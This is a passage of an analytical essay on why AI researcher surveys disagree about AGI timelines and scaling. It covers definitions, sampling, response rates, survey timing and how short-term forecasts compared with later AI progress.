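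Researchers can misjudge their colleagues' views. In a survey by Michael and colleagues, NLP researchers overestimated their peers' support for scaling by 30 percentage points. Agreement may also come slowly, since Cybernews's respondents disagreed about whether AGI already exists, although they all had the same definition. It's also unclear who would vote. The institute launched the panel in 2025 with plans to run it until 2028, so somebody would have to assemble another one to judge what happens in 2050.

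The institute had already had trouble with this kind of wording. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each one was closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics, including the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who published a detailed analysis, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Similarly, a panelist could be almost certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of her colleagues to say that it was. The institute then corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

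The AGI question from 2026 avoids that mistake, because the 80% is the probability that most of the panel will agree. But it is still a forecast about a vote, so reading it as an 80% chance of AGI this century requires assuming that the panel will recognise AGI when it arrives and won't declare it too early.

### How far definitions explain the conflict

A researcher can doubt that scaling leads to AGI and still forecast an early date if the two answers use different definitions. A member of the AAAI might think that AGI has to learn from experience throughout its life, as people do, and that no amount of scaling will achieve this. If Cybernews then asked her about its much easier target, she could reasonably answer "within two years".

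The explanation works much less well for the AI Impacts survey, because HLMI is already extremely demanding. The AAAI survey's doubters would have to mean something even harder by AGI, but most definitions of AGI are easier to meet than HLMI. If AGI is easier, it should arrive before HLMI, which makes the HLMI forecasts even harder to reconcile with doubts about AGI.

The formula from the previous section shows the size of this effect. Our researcher gave scaling a 20% chance of being enough and needed a 40% chance of success from other methods to reach even odds by 2042. Suppose those even odds are for HLMI, and she gives AGI, which she thinks is easier, a 60% chance by the same year. If her views on scaling stay the same, the chance of success from other methods would have to be about 53%.

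AGI can be understood as harder to achieve than HLMI. The definition of HLMI refers to "machines", so a million specialised systems could meet it together, while many people think of AGI as a single system that can do any task. Some may also require AGI to be conscious or to reason as people do, however good its results are. A respondent with such a view could expect HLMI by 2042 and doubt that scaling will ever lead to AGI. This probably describes a minority, because a set of specialised machines that could do every task, including designing new machines, would be general in most of the ways that matter.

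The conflict looks much smaller under FAOL. Its 50% year is 2098, so with the same assumptions about scaling, the other methods need only about a 0.7% chance of success per year, compared with 2.8% for 2042. Most people who doubt scaling could easily accept that. How much conflict there is to explain therefore depends on which of AI Impacts' two dates one takes as the researchers' forecast, and nobody has shown which is closer to what they believe. The two dates are 56 years apart, about three times the 19 years by which the HLMI forecast has moved since 2016.

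Researchers can also doubt current methods and give early dates when the definition stays the same. Cybernews found both the doubt and the early dates using one definition of AGI for both of its questions. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI before asking when it would arrive. Respondents could choose several approaches, and 37% of responses included faster hardware, 36% large datasets and 33% a method still completely unknown. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between these choices and the dates people gave.

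Müller and Bostrom's respondents used the same definition for both questions, yet their views about the method were still little guide to when they expected it to succeed. This is only a partial parallel to current doubts about scaling, because the respondents were naming approaches that might contribute, not judging whether scaling is enough, and in 2013 nobody had seen a modern language model.

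## Who was asked and who replied

The surveys reached different researchers, so their results could have differed even if they had all defined AGI the same way. If most of the AAAI's respondents were sceptical of scaling and most of AI Impacts' respondents believed in it, the two results would reflect a disagreement between two groups, and no individual researcher would have to hold both views.

### How the surveys found their respondents

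A survey's *sampling frame* is the list of people its organisers choose from when sending invitations. If the frame is clear, outsiders can work out who could have replied and how many did.

Readers can't calculate a response rate for the AAAI's survey because Francesca Rossi, in her introduction to the AAAI report, gives the number of respondents, 475, but not the number of people invited. She explains that the panel wanted to include the opinion of the whole AAAI community, and that the society's office staff prepared and delivered the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave a corporate research environment. About 20% were students. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%.

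If the people who answered the scaling question had the same mix of affiliations as the whole sample, at least 64% of academics doubted scaling. That minimum assumes that all the non-academics, 33% of the total, doubted it, which leaves academics to make up the other 43 percentage points of the 76%. The share of non-academics who doubted it could be anywhere from 27% to 100%. The 76% could therefore reflect a consensus across universities and companies, or an opinion much more common in universities.

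The NLP Community Metasurvey defined its target group more clearly, as people who had recently published a minimum number of papers at computational linguistics venues. Grace and colleagues report that 327 of the 6,323 people in this group, or about 5%, took part.

AI Impacts gives the most detail about whom it surveyed. For its 2023 survey, it collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It found email addresses for 92% of them and wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. It received 2,778 responses from the remaining 18,459.

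In December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing the 23% that came from people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | People contacted or eligible | Respondents | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues 2019 | 2,652 authors at NeurIPS or ICML | 524 | 20% |
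| NLP Community Metasurvey 2022 | 6,323 eligible researchers | 327 | 5% |
| AI Impacts 2022 | Random half of the authors at NeurIPS or ICML | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts 2023 | 18,459 working addresses from six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| AI Impacts 2024 | 19,874 addresses from the same six venues | 2,052, of whom 1,580 analysed | 10% |
| AAAI 2025 | Its own community, number not given | 475 | Unknown |
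| Cybernews 2026 | Published AI researchers, number not given | 103 | Unknown |

Low response rates are normal for large surveys. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. However, a normal response rate doesn't mean that the respondents are representative.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes its panel as top AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. Many of them don't do AI research, so the panel's median year of 2050 for AGI isn't a forecast by the field the way AI Impacts' 2042 is.

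### Who is likely to be missing

The AAAI was founded in 1979, when most AI researchers worked on symbolic methods, and it still attracts people who work on logic, planning and search. They have professional reasons to think that neural networks must be combined with other methods. Respondents thought human-level reasoning would require a high share of symbolic techniques, which is consistent with many of them having this background, though some may have come to favour symbolic methods because they doubted scaling, whatever their training. Students made up a fifth of the sample, so the respondents weren't all veterans.

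Many respondents also picked topics close to their own work. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 79% said reasoning was relevant to their research. The questions on AGI may likewise have attracted people with a special interest in AGI, but that group includes both keen advocates and persistent critics.

AI Impacts' list includes only people who published at a leading venue in the previous year, so older researchers who now mostly manage others can easily drop off it. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had started in 2018 or later, when neural networks already dominated the field. These newer researchers might be more comfortable with current methods than the AAAI's community is.

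Both surveys probably reached too few people from the frontier companies, the handful of firms that build the most capable models. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts expects people from these companies to be underrepresented in its 2024 sample because the companies publish less and less at the six venues. In the AAAI survey, 19% of respondents worked in corporate research, but that category covers every kind of company, and AAAI doesn't show how many of them worked on frontier models.

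But the absence of frontier researchers can't explain why the two results differ. Suppose they should make up 10% of AI Impacts' sample, and would give HLMI an 80% chance by 2042 where everyone else gives it 50%. Including them would raise the average to 53%. If the average rises by one percentage point per year, as it did in the 2023 fixed-years answers, that would move the 50% year about three years earlier. If they also had more faith in scaling than other researchers, including them in the AAAI's survey would lower the 76%. Their absence would then make both surveys look more sceptical than the whole field is, which doesn't explain why one looks so much more sceptical than the other.

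The two surveys also sampled from overlapping groups. Someone who presented a paper at the AAAI's conference in 2023 was eligible for AI Impacts' 2024 survey, and could have answered the AAAI's questionnaire within a few months of it. We don't know how many people answered both, and outsiders can't match the two sets of answers because AI Impacts promises its respondents anonymity.

### Measured differences between groups

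The largest known difference in HLMI forecasts is between regions. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents from Asia collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. Grace and colleagues found that in 2022 and 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia also gave significantly earlier dates than those with degrees from North America. In 2023, respondents with degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those from all other regions combined.

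The AAAI's sample had a smaller share of people from Asia, but this would change a forecast only slightly. Of the 1,609 people in AI Impacts' regional comparison for 2023, 39% had studied in Asia, while 20% of the AAAI's respondents listed Asia as their region. If AI Impacts' sample had also been 20% Asian, its forecast date would have been only about two years later, based on the 11-year regional difference (0.19 × 11). Even with the 44-year difference from 2016, the date would have been only about eight years later. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the AAAI's North American respondents must have studied in Asia.

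Grace and colleagues also compared authors from the original two conferences with authors from the four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023. One of the four was the AAAI's conference, so this comes closer to comparing the AAAI's community with everyone else. The two groups' 50% years for HLMI differed by only about three months. For the full automation of labor, the difference was about six years, which is still small for a forecast more than 90 years ahead.

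If the AAAI's community were far more sceptical about timing than other researchers, the HLMI dates should have differed more than they did. This test is indirect because it pools AAAI authors with those from three other venues, including ICLR, where most papers are about neural networks. People who publish at the AAAI's conference also may not belong to the society or have answered its survey. The anonymised 2023 answers are public, and if they record where each person had published, anyone could calculate a separate date for AAAI authors.

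Grace and colleagues found no significant effect on HLMI forecasts when they divided some respondents into four groups by time in the field, or when they grouped them by how often other papers cited their work. But each group contained only 36 to 65 people. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, as the fixed-years answers roughly suggest, the difference between two groups of 55 has a margin of error of about 11 points. If the forecast probability rises by one point per year, a real difference of up to a decade between senior and junior researchers could have gone undetected.

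The evidence on whether researchers in academia and industry hold different views is mixed. Grace and colleagues don't report separate HLMI dates for the two groups, only their opinions on whether HLMI would be good or bad. The median respondent in industry gave an extremely good outcome a 12.75% chance, compared with 10% in academia, and both gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. In Field's survey of 111 experts, people in industry were slightly more sceptical than academics that existing methods could produce AGI. In the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical, but about explosive growth in AI rather than about scaling.

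These findings don't necessarily conflict. Field and colleagues compared academics with researchers at frontier companies, but "industry" can also include people who build fraud detection software for banks. Researchers at frontier companies see unreleased results and may know of improvements that outsiders don't. They also have money and careers at stake in the method. Either could make them more optimistic, so a gap between them and academics would not show which group was right.

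### What the checks on non-respondents can detect

*Non-response bias* occurs when people who answer a survey have different opinions from those who don't. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader called lilly argued that researchers who aren't very concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. The same could be true of people who find talk of human-level machines silly.

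AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also offered participants $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which a paid group responded at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid one. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of the rest reached the end. Most of the people whose absence could have biased the results therefore never saw a question. But the invitation linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers, so recipients could have guessed what the survey would ask about.

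To check whether people who replied differed from those who didn't, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people from Asia were 84% as likely.

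Differences like these only matter if the groups have different opinions. Suppose 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, compared with about 18% of respondents. With a 15% response rate, people in industry would make up 28% of the whole list. If they gave HLMI a chance 20 points higher than academics did, weighting them correctly would raise the average by only two points and move the date about two years earlier. The same correction for Asian researchers, using the 11-year difference, would move it less than a year earlier. Both corrections make the forecast slightly more optimistic, so neither brings it closer to the views of the AAAI's doubters.

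The comparison can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar backgrounds. Two professors of the same age at the same university may disagree completely about AGI, and their web pages won't show which of them is more likely to answer a survey about it. When only 15% of people reply, the average for the whole list depends mostly on the other 85%. If non-respondents in 2023 would have given HLMI by 2047 a chance ten points lower than respondents did, the average for everyone would have been 41.5% instead of 50%, and it would not have reached 50% until the mid-2050s.

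AI Impacts has further evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample: only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. But this also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had not studied the question closely, so they may be less accurate. AI Impacts also found that people who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment of 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. These figures are about risk, so they are weak evidence of whether the two groups would give different dates.

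### Whether a falling response moved the date

The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Part of the drop may come from the calculation, because the 2023 rate leaves out addresses that failed. It was 14% with them included. If the people who stopped replying were more sceptical than those who continued, the forecast could have moved from 2047 to 2042 without anyone changing their opinion.

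For every 100 people contacted, about 14 replied in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Moving the forecast five years earlier requires the average probability of HLMI to rise by about five points. For the drop in replies to explain the whole move, the four people who no longer replied would need to have given a probability 17.5 points lower than the ten who did. Their forecasts would then be about 17 years later, a larger gap than the 11 years between Asian-educated researchers and the rest.

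The falling response rate could have caused some of the move to an earlier date, but probably not all of it. If the missing four had been five points more sceptical than the other ten, losing them would have raised the average by 1.4 points and moved the date more than a year earlier. The drop in the response rate from 17% to 15% between 2022 and 2023 is far too small to explain the 13-year move in that period.

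### How different two groups would have to be

To see how much the makeup of the samples might explain, suppose the field has only two kinds of researcher: neural network specialists and traditionalists, who trained mainly in symbolic AI. Suppose also that traditionalists make up 80% of the AAAI's sample but only 30% of AI Impacts'. How different would the two groups' opinions have to be for 76% of the AAAI's sample to doubt scaling, but only half of AI Impacts'?

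Call the share of doubters *a* among traditionalists and *b* among specialists:

0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.76

0.3*a* + 0.7*b* = 0.50

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.5(*a* − *b*) = 0.26, so the two groups must differ by 52 percentage points. About 86% of traditionalists would doubt scaling, compared with 34% of specialists. If the gap were any wider, doubters would be a minority in AI Impacts' sample.

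The required gap depends on how much the samples differ. In the next table, traditionalists always make up 80% of the AAAI's sample, and only their share of AI Impacts' sample changes.

| Traditionalists in AI Impacts' sample | Gap needed | Doubters among traditionalists | Doubters among specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43 points | 85% | 41% |
| 30% | 52 points | 86% | 34% |
| 40% | 65 points | 89% | 24% |
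| 50% | 87 points | 93% | 7% |
| 60% | 130 points | Impossible | Impossible |

These shares are all invented, but they show that who is in a sample can turn a large majority into a minority only if the samples have very different mixes of groups and those groups hold very different views. If traditionalists were 60% of AI Impacts' sample, even complete disagreement between the two groups wouldn't be enough.

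Nobody has measured a gap this large between two sizeable groups of AI researchers on scaling, and the NLP Community Metasurvey is evidence against one. By 2022 most NLP researchers worked with neural language models, yet 83% of those who took a side rejected the survey's claim about scaling. That claim was stronger than the AAAI's, but it would still be surprising if only a third of neural network specialists doubted scaling when so many researchers who used language models every day did.

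### The missing comparison

Differences between the samples could explain part of the gap between the AAAI's doubt about scaling and AI Impacts' early dates. People in the AAAI's sample are more likely than those in AI Impacts' to be North American, and probably more likely to have a background in symbolic AI. Both traits make doubt about scaling or a later forecast somewhat more likely. But AI Impacts' forecast has moved earlier since 2022 within one series of surveys, and neither the new venues nor the lower response rate can account for most of that change.

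The published results don't allow a proper comparison of the two surveys. We can't reweight the AAAI's answers to match AI Impacts' sample, because the results don't show how many of the doubters were academics, students or symbolic researchers. We also don't know whether AI Impacts' respondents doubt scaling less than the AAAI's, because AI Impacts has never asked them. They may doubt it just as much, in which case there is no difference of opinion for the makeup of the samples to explain.

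AI Impacts could easily find out whether its own respondents doubt scaling by putting the AAAI's question to a random subset of them, as it already does with many of its questions. With 300 answers, the margin of error would be less than six percentage points, small enough to distinguish 76% from a minority. The same people would also have given dates for HLMI, so the answers would show whether researchers who doubt scaling expect HLMI later than their colleagues do.

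## When the surveys were held, and what has happened since

Two otherwise identical groups of researchers could give different answers if one had seen better AI than the other. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in July 2022 had never used ChatGPT, while those who answered the Cybernews poll in October 2026 had seen almost four years of its successors. Comparing the AAAI and AI Impacts surveys therefore requires knowing whether their respondents were judging the same technology.

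### A calendar of surveys and releases

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2019 survey, which used reworded versions of many of AI Impacts' questions, and gives the dates of the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues give exact dates for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The table shows when the surveys took place relative to OpenAI's best-known releases.

| When | Survey | OpenAI release |
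|---|---|---|
| 3 May–28 June 2016 | AI Impacts 2016 | |
| 16 September–13 October 2019, and 10–14 March 2020 | Zhang and colleagues | |
| June 2020 | | GPT-3 |
| May–June 2022 | NLP Community Metasurvey | |
| 12 June–3 August 2022 | AI Impacts 2022 | |
| November 2022 | | ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | | GPT-4 |
| 5–24 October 2023 | AI Impacts 2023 | |
| September 2024 | | o1-preview, its first reasoning model |
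| December 2024 | AI Impacts 2024 | |
| Between summer 2024 and early March 2025 | AAAI | |
| February 2025 | | GPT-4.5 |
| August 2025 | | GPT-5 |
| 1–9 October 2026 | Cybernews | |

Both 2022 surveys closed before ChatGPT came out. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance then moved from 2060 to 2047 over 14 months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The new systems are the obvious explanation, but Grace and colleagues point out that researchers also saw two widely signed open letters about AI safety and governments starting to discuss regulation in that time. A respondent could have moved her forecast earlier because GPT-4 solved problems she had thought were years away, or because her colleagues had begun to talk about human-level AI as a serious prospect.

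New models don't always move the forecast. GPT-3 had been available for two years when AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey, and the 50% year was only one year earlier than in 2016. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, ran on a descendant of GPT-3, so part of what changed then was probably how many researchers had talked to a language model themselves.

The AAAI's survey is harder to date. Francesca Rossi's introduction to the report gives dates only for the whole project, which ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Rossi announced the finished report at the society's 2025 conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) places that conference in February and March. The AAAI's members must therefore have answered between about June 2024 and early March 2025. AI Impacts ran its survey in December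 2024, so the two were at most about six months apart and may have overlapped.

Six months is too short to explain much. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in the 14 months before December 2024, or about two years every six months. There is no such series for doubt about scaling, but a crude comparison is possible. If the AAAI's 76% and the Cybernews poll's 52.4% had come from the same question and the same kind of people, doubt would have fallen by about 24 percentage points in roughly 20 months, or seven points in six months. At that rate, the AAAI would still have found that about 69% doubted scaling if it had asked six months later.

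The release of o1-preview may complicate matters, because people who answered the AAAI survey in July or August 2024 had not yet seen a public reasoning model from OpenAI, while AI Impacts' respondents in December had. However, the AAAI panel was still working on its report after reasoning models appeared. The report cites the paper on R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and still concludes that language models need more research before anyone can guarantee their reasoning is correct. The panel would probably have noticed if reasoning models had resolved most AAAI members' doubts.

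### Whether the same people changed their minds

AI Impacts contacts a new list of authors for every survey, so a change in its forecast could come from different respondents or changed opinions. Only Zhang and colleagues have asked the same researchers twice. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 responses and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier forecast. These people saw the 2016 definition of HLMI again.

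In 2016 the 49 respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062. In 2019, a little over three years later, they gave it the same chance of arriving by 2076, so the expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57.

Zhang and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant. With only 49 people, a few unusual answers can move the date a long way. The result is therefore poor evidence that researchers became more pessimistic, but it also does not support the idea that individual researchers were already moving their forecasts earlier before ChatGPT.

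Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of authors in 2019, whose 50% year was 2060. By the same method, they calculated 2058 for the 2016 sample, so opinion appeared to have hardly changed. AI Impacts gives 2061 for 2016 because it averages the respondents' curves, while Zhang and colleagues took the median of the two numbers that define each curve.

But the new sample forecast when machines would be better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This is an easier target than the 2016 definition, which covered every task, so it should have produced an earlier date. Since it didn't, opinion about the original target may have moved somewhat later, as it did among the 49.

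Between 2016 and 2019, forecasts for narrower tasks moved earlier while the date for HLMI stayed the same. In 2016 researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 that date was 2034, 25 years earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the HLMI date moved by 13 years, while the dates for the 32 tasks moved by an average of one. Researchers evidently don't arrive at a date for HLMI by combining their forecasts for particular tasks.

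Changes in the sample can't explain most of the jump in forecasts between 2022 and 2023, so many researchers probably did change their minds. Nobody surveyed the 2022 respondents again in 2023. Doing so would have shown how many changed their minds, and an added question about scaling would have shown whether those people believed in it or doubted it.

### How "current approaches" changed meaning

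Until 2024, developers improved language models mostly by training larger networks on more text. OpenAI relied much more on reinforcement learning to train o1-preview. In this kind of training, a model gets problems whose answers a program can check, such as solving an equation or writing a piece of code. The model makes many attempts, and the program marks them. The training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The finished model generally does better when it has more time before it answers. Developers have since used these models to build agents that can work for hours.

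A researcher who said in January 2025 that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI may or may not have counted all this among those approaches.

There is a good case for counting recent AI progress as scaling. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) names four drivers of that progress: pretraining (learning to predict text), reinforcement learning, the computation a model uses while answering, and the software that turns a model into an agent. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and described agents as "the next stage of scaling". He had expected all four drivers to keep working through 2028, and thinks they have so far.

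Sam Altman of OpenAI defines scaling just as broadly. Jensen and colleagues quote his claim that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which means that each tenfold increase in resources would raise intelligence by about the same amount. By this definition, a company that runs its model ten times as long on each answer is scaling it just as much as one that trains it with ten times the computation. The methods weren't new in 2024 either. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and reasoning models still start out as large networks that predict text.

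The best evidence for the opposite view comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used to train AI models. It estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable. If scaling means more computing power, more data and a larger network, this improvement did not come from scaling. OpenAI used its computing power differently, and a sceptic could say that this is the kind of new idea she had thought was necessary.

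Supporters of scaling can reply that OpenAI had found a better use for its computing power and would now scale that. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably take more training compute again. So its estimate counts against the claim that a better model always requires a larger training run, but it doesn't show that developers have stopped relying on scale.

Experts have even classified the same type of system both as a continuation of the current approach and as an alternative to it. In a July 2025 paper for the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research, Jensen and colleagues described six directions that might replace the current paradigm of deep neural networks and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). One is multi-agent AI, in which a planner, a coder and a critic might divide up a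 task and check each other's work. Todd would call a team of agents like this a continuation of scaling.

Another of their six directions is neuro-symbolic AI, the hybrid of neural and symbolic methods that many of the AAAI's respondents thought important. They say current efforts include language models that call symbolic tools. An agent that writes a program, runs it and has a second agent review the result arguably already belongs to two of the six directions. But their longer-term goal is a much closer combination than a language model with a calculator, one in which developers could train the neural and symbolic parts together.

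Jensen and colleagues also give a historical reason for doubting scaling. Symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each dominated AI for a time. People hailed each one as the start of a new age, and each led to important applications before something else replaced it. Three cases are a small sample, and deep learning has attracted far more money than its predecessors, so it might last longer. Jensen and colleagues add that a paradigm's successor is often obvious only in retrospect. If so, researchers could be several years into a new paradigm before they agree that it has begun.

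All this affects how to compare surveys from different years. Suppose a researcher has the following opinions and never changes them:

| What would be enough for AGI | Her probability |
|---|---|
| Larger models trained on more text | 20% |
| The same, but only with extensive reinforcement learning and agents | 15% |
| Only something else | 65% |

In January 2025 she takes "current approaches" to mean larger models trained on more text, and gives them a 20% chance of leading to AGI. By October 2026 every leading company uses reinforcement learning and agents, so she counts these as current too and gives current approaches a 35% chance. Her doubt appears to have shrunk by 15 points, but her expectations haven't changed.

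This could partly explain why the Cybernews poll found less doubt than the AAAI survey did. It also means that those who still had doubts in October 2026 were making a stronger claim. A researcher who said then that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough was probably saying that reasoning models and agents are not enough, while the AAAI's respondents may have had only larger chatbots in mind.

Future surveys could reduce the confusion by naming specific techniques. The phrase "larger language models, trained further by reinforcement learning and able to use tools" is clumsy, but it would mean much the same to a respondent in 2028 as in 2026.

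### How researchers' shorter forecasts have turned out

It will be a long time before anyone can check a forecast for 2042, but researchers have also made predictions about the next few years, which give some idea of whether they tend to expect too much or too little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that nobody can have a track record on AGI itself, so a good record on smaller questions would be only indirect evidence.

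Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible for AI within ten years. They expected several to be feasible by 2028, including building a payment processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose) without help. That deadline has not yet passed. Even when it does, the forecasts may be hard to score, because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. A task could therefore count as feasible even if no laboratory had built an AI that does it.

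The result is clearer in mathematics. In 2023, researchers put proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem among the tasks furthest in the future, along with wiring a house. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize for a solution. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't yet validated the proof, and doing so could take several years, but Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

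Someone with a 50% year of 2054 also gives some chance to 2026, so an early result doesn't automatically make a probability forecast wrong. But that chance must have been small. A gamma curve with the shape that matched the typical HLMI answers in 2023 (*k* = 1.5), stretched to reach 50% in 2054, gives a chance of less than 2% by September 2026. If the proof is right, most respondents who gave dates like these were badly surprised. There may not have been many of them, since AI Impacts gives each respondent only four of the tasks, which produced around 250 answers per task in 2023.

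The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had been more optimistic about mathematics, but its members disagreed. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it a chance of 30% or less.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened. The next table gives his main results. METR, which is named in the table, is an organisation that tests how long a task AI can handle. Its 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that AI completes four times out of five.

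| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
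| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts were too low in every row. On the two tests, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical expert's forecast was less accurate than his. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, though he thinks only slightly. Portfolio also reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the panel's forecasts.

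Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued publicly for early AGI and chose which forecasts to discuss. But he is open about his mistakes. Of five forecasts he made for the panel, three fell within his range and the other two were much too slow. He also thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42% of the test's problems in June 2026, so scores from before and after the correction may not be strictly comparable, though this could hardly account for a rise from 40% to 94%.

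### Why forecasters were too slow

Todd gives two reasons for his errors, which other forecasters may also have made. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. He therefore often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

His other mistake was to misjudge how test scores rise. He says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model starts at 2%, and its odds of solving a typical problem double every few months. It would score about 4% after one doubling, 40% after five and 95% after ten. Someone who extended the first rise in a straight line would expect only 12% after five. Even if the underlying progress is steady, a test can look almost impossible for a long time and then, within a year or so, become too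 easy to be of much use.

Researchers who forecast HLMI may be making a similar mistake, but we can't assume they are. A test has a fixed list of problems and a maximum score, whereas HLMI includes every task people do, including those that still need a person, such as wiring a house. Nobody knows how the hardest of these tasks compare with the ones AI has already mastered.

People who expected AI to pass difficult tests quickly were right, and so were people who expected the rest of the economy to change slowly. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and he says there hasn't been one. *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes an especially fast route to AGI, underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But Todd cites an estimate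 that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

### Why this doesn't refute the doubt about scaling

Researchers who underestimated progress on tests may still be right to doubt that scaling leads to AGI, because a method can produce impressive results for years without reaching it.

The tests also measure some abilities much better than others. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, most clearly in mathematics and programming. A model can score 94% on FrontierMath and still have weaknesses the AAAI panel named, such as the inability to learn continuously.

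Still, the results should change a doubter's opinion somewhat, depending on how surprising they would be if she were right. Suppose she gave scaling a 20% chance of being enough, or odds of one to four, and thinks the progress of 2025 and 2026 is twice as likely if scaling is enough as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, she should double her odds to two to four, a probability of 33%, so she would still think scaling is unlikely to be enough.

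| How many times likelier the results are if scaling is enough | Her new probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 67% |

The right row depends on why she doubted scaling. If she thought the obstacle was that models can't go on learning after training, success at mathematics is nearly as likely either way, and she should stay close to 20%. If she thought language models could only repeat and recombine what they had read, hundreds of solved research problems should make her doubt that view a good deal. The gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights turned out smaller than Todd had expected. She might also decide that reinforcement learning was the missing idea, in which case the results confirm her view that larger models trained on text would not have been enough, but could also move her date for AGI much earlier.

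The AAAI's respondents probably had a mixture of these reasons for doubt, and the society hasn't surveyed them again. Some must have had reasons that now look weak, while others can reasonably say that nothing since the survey has addressed their objection.

### A forecast that moved later

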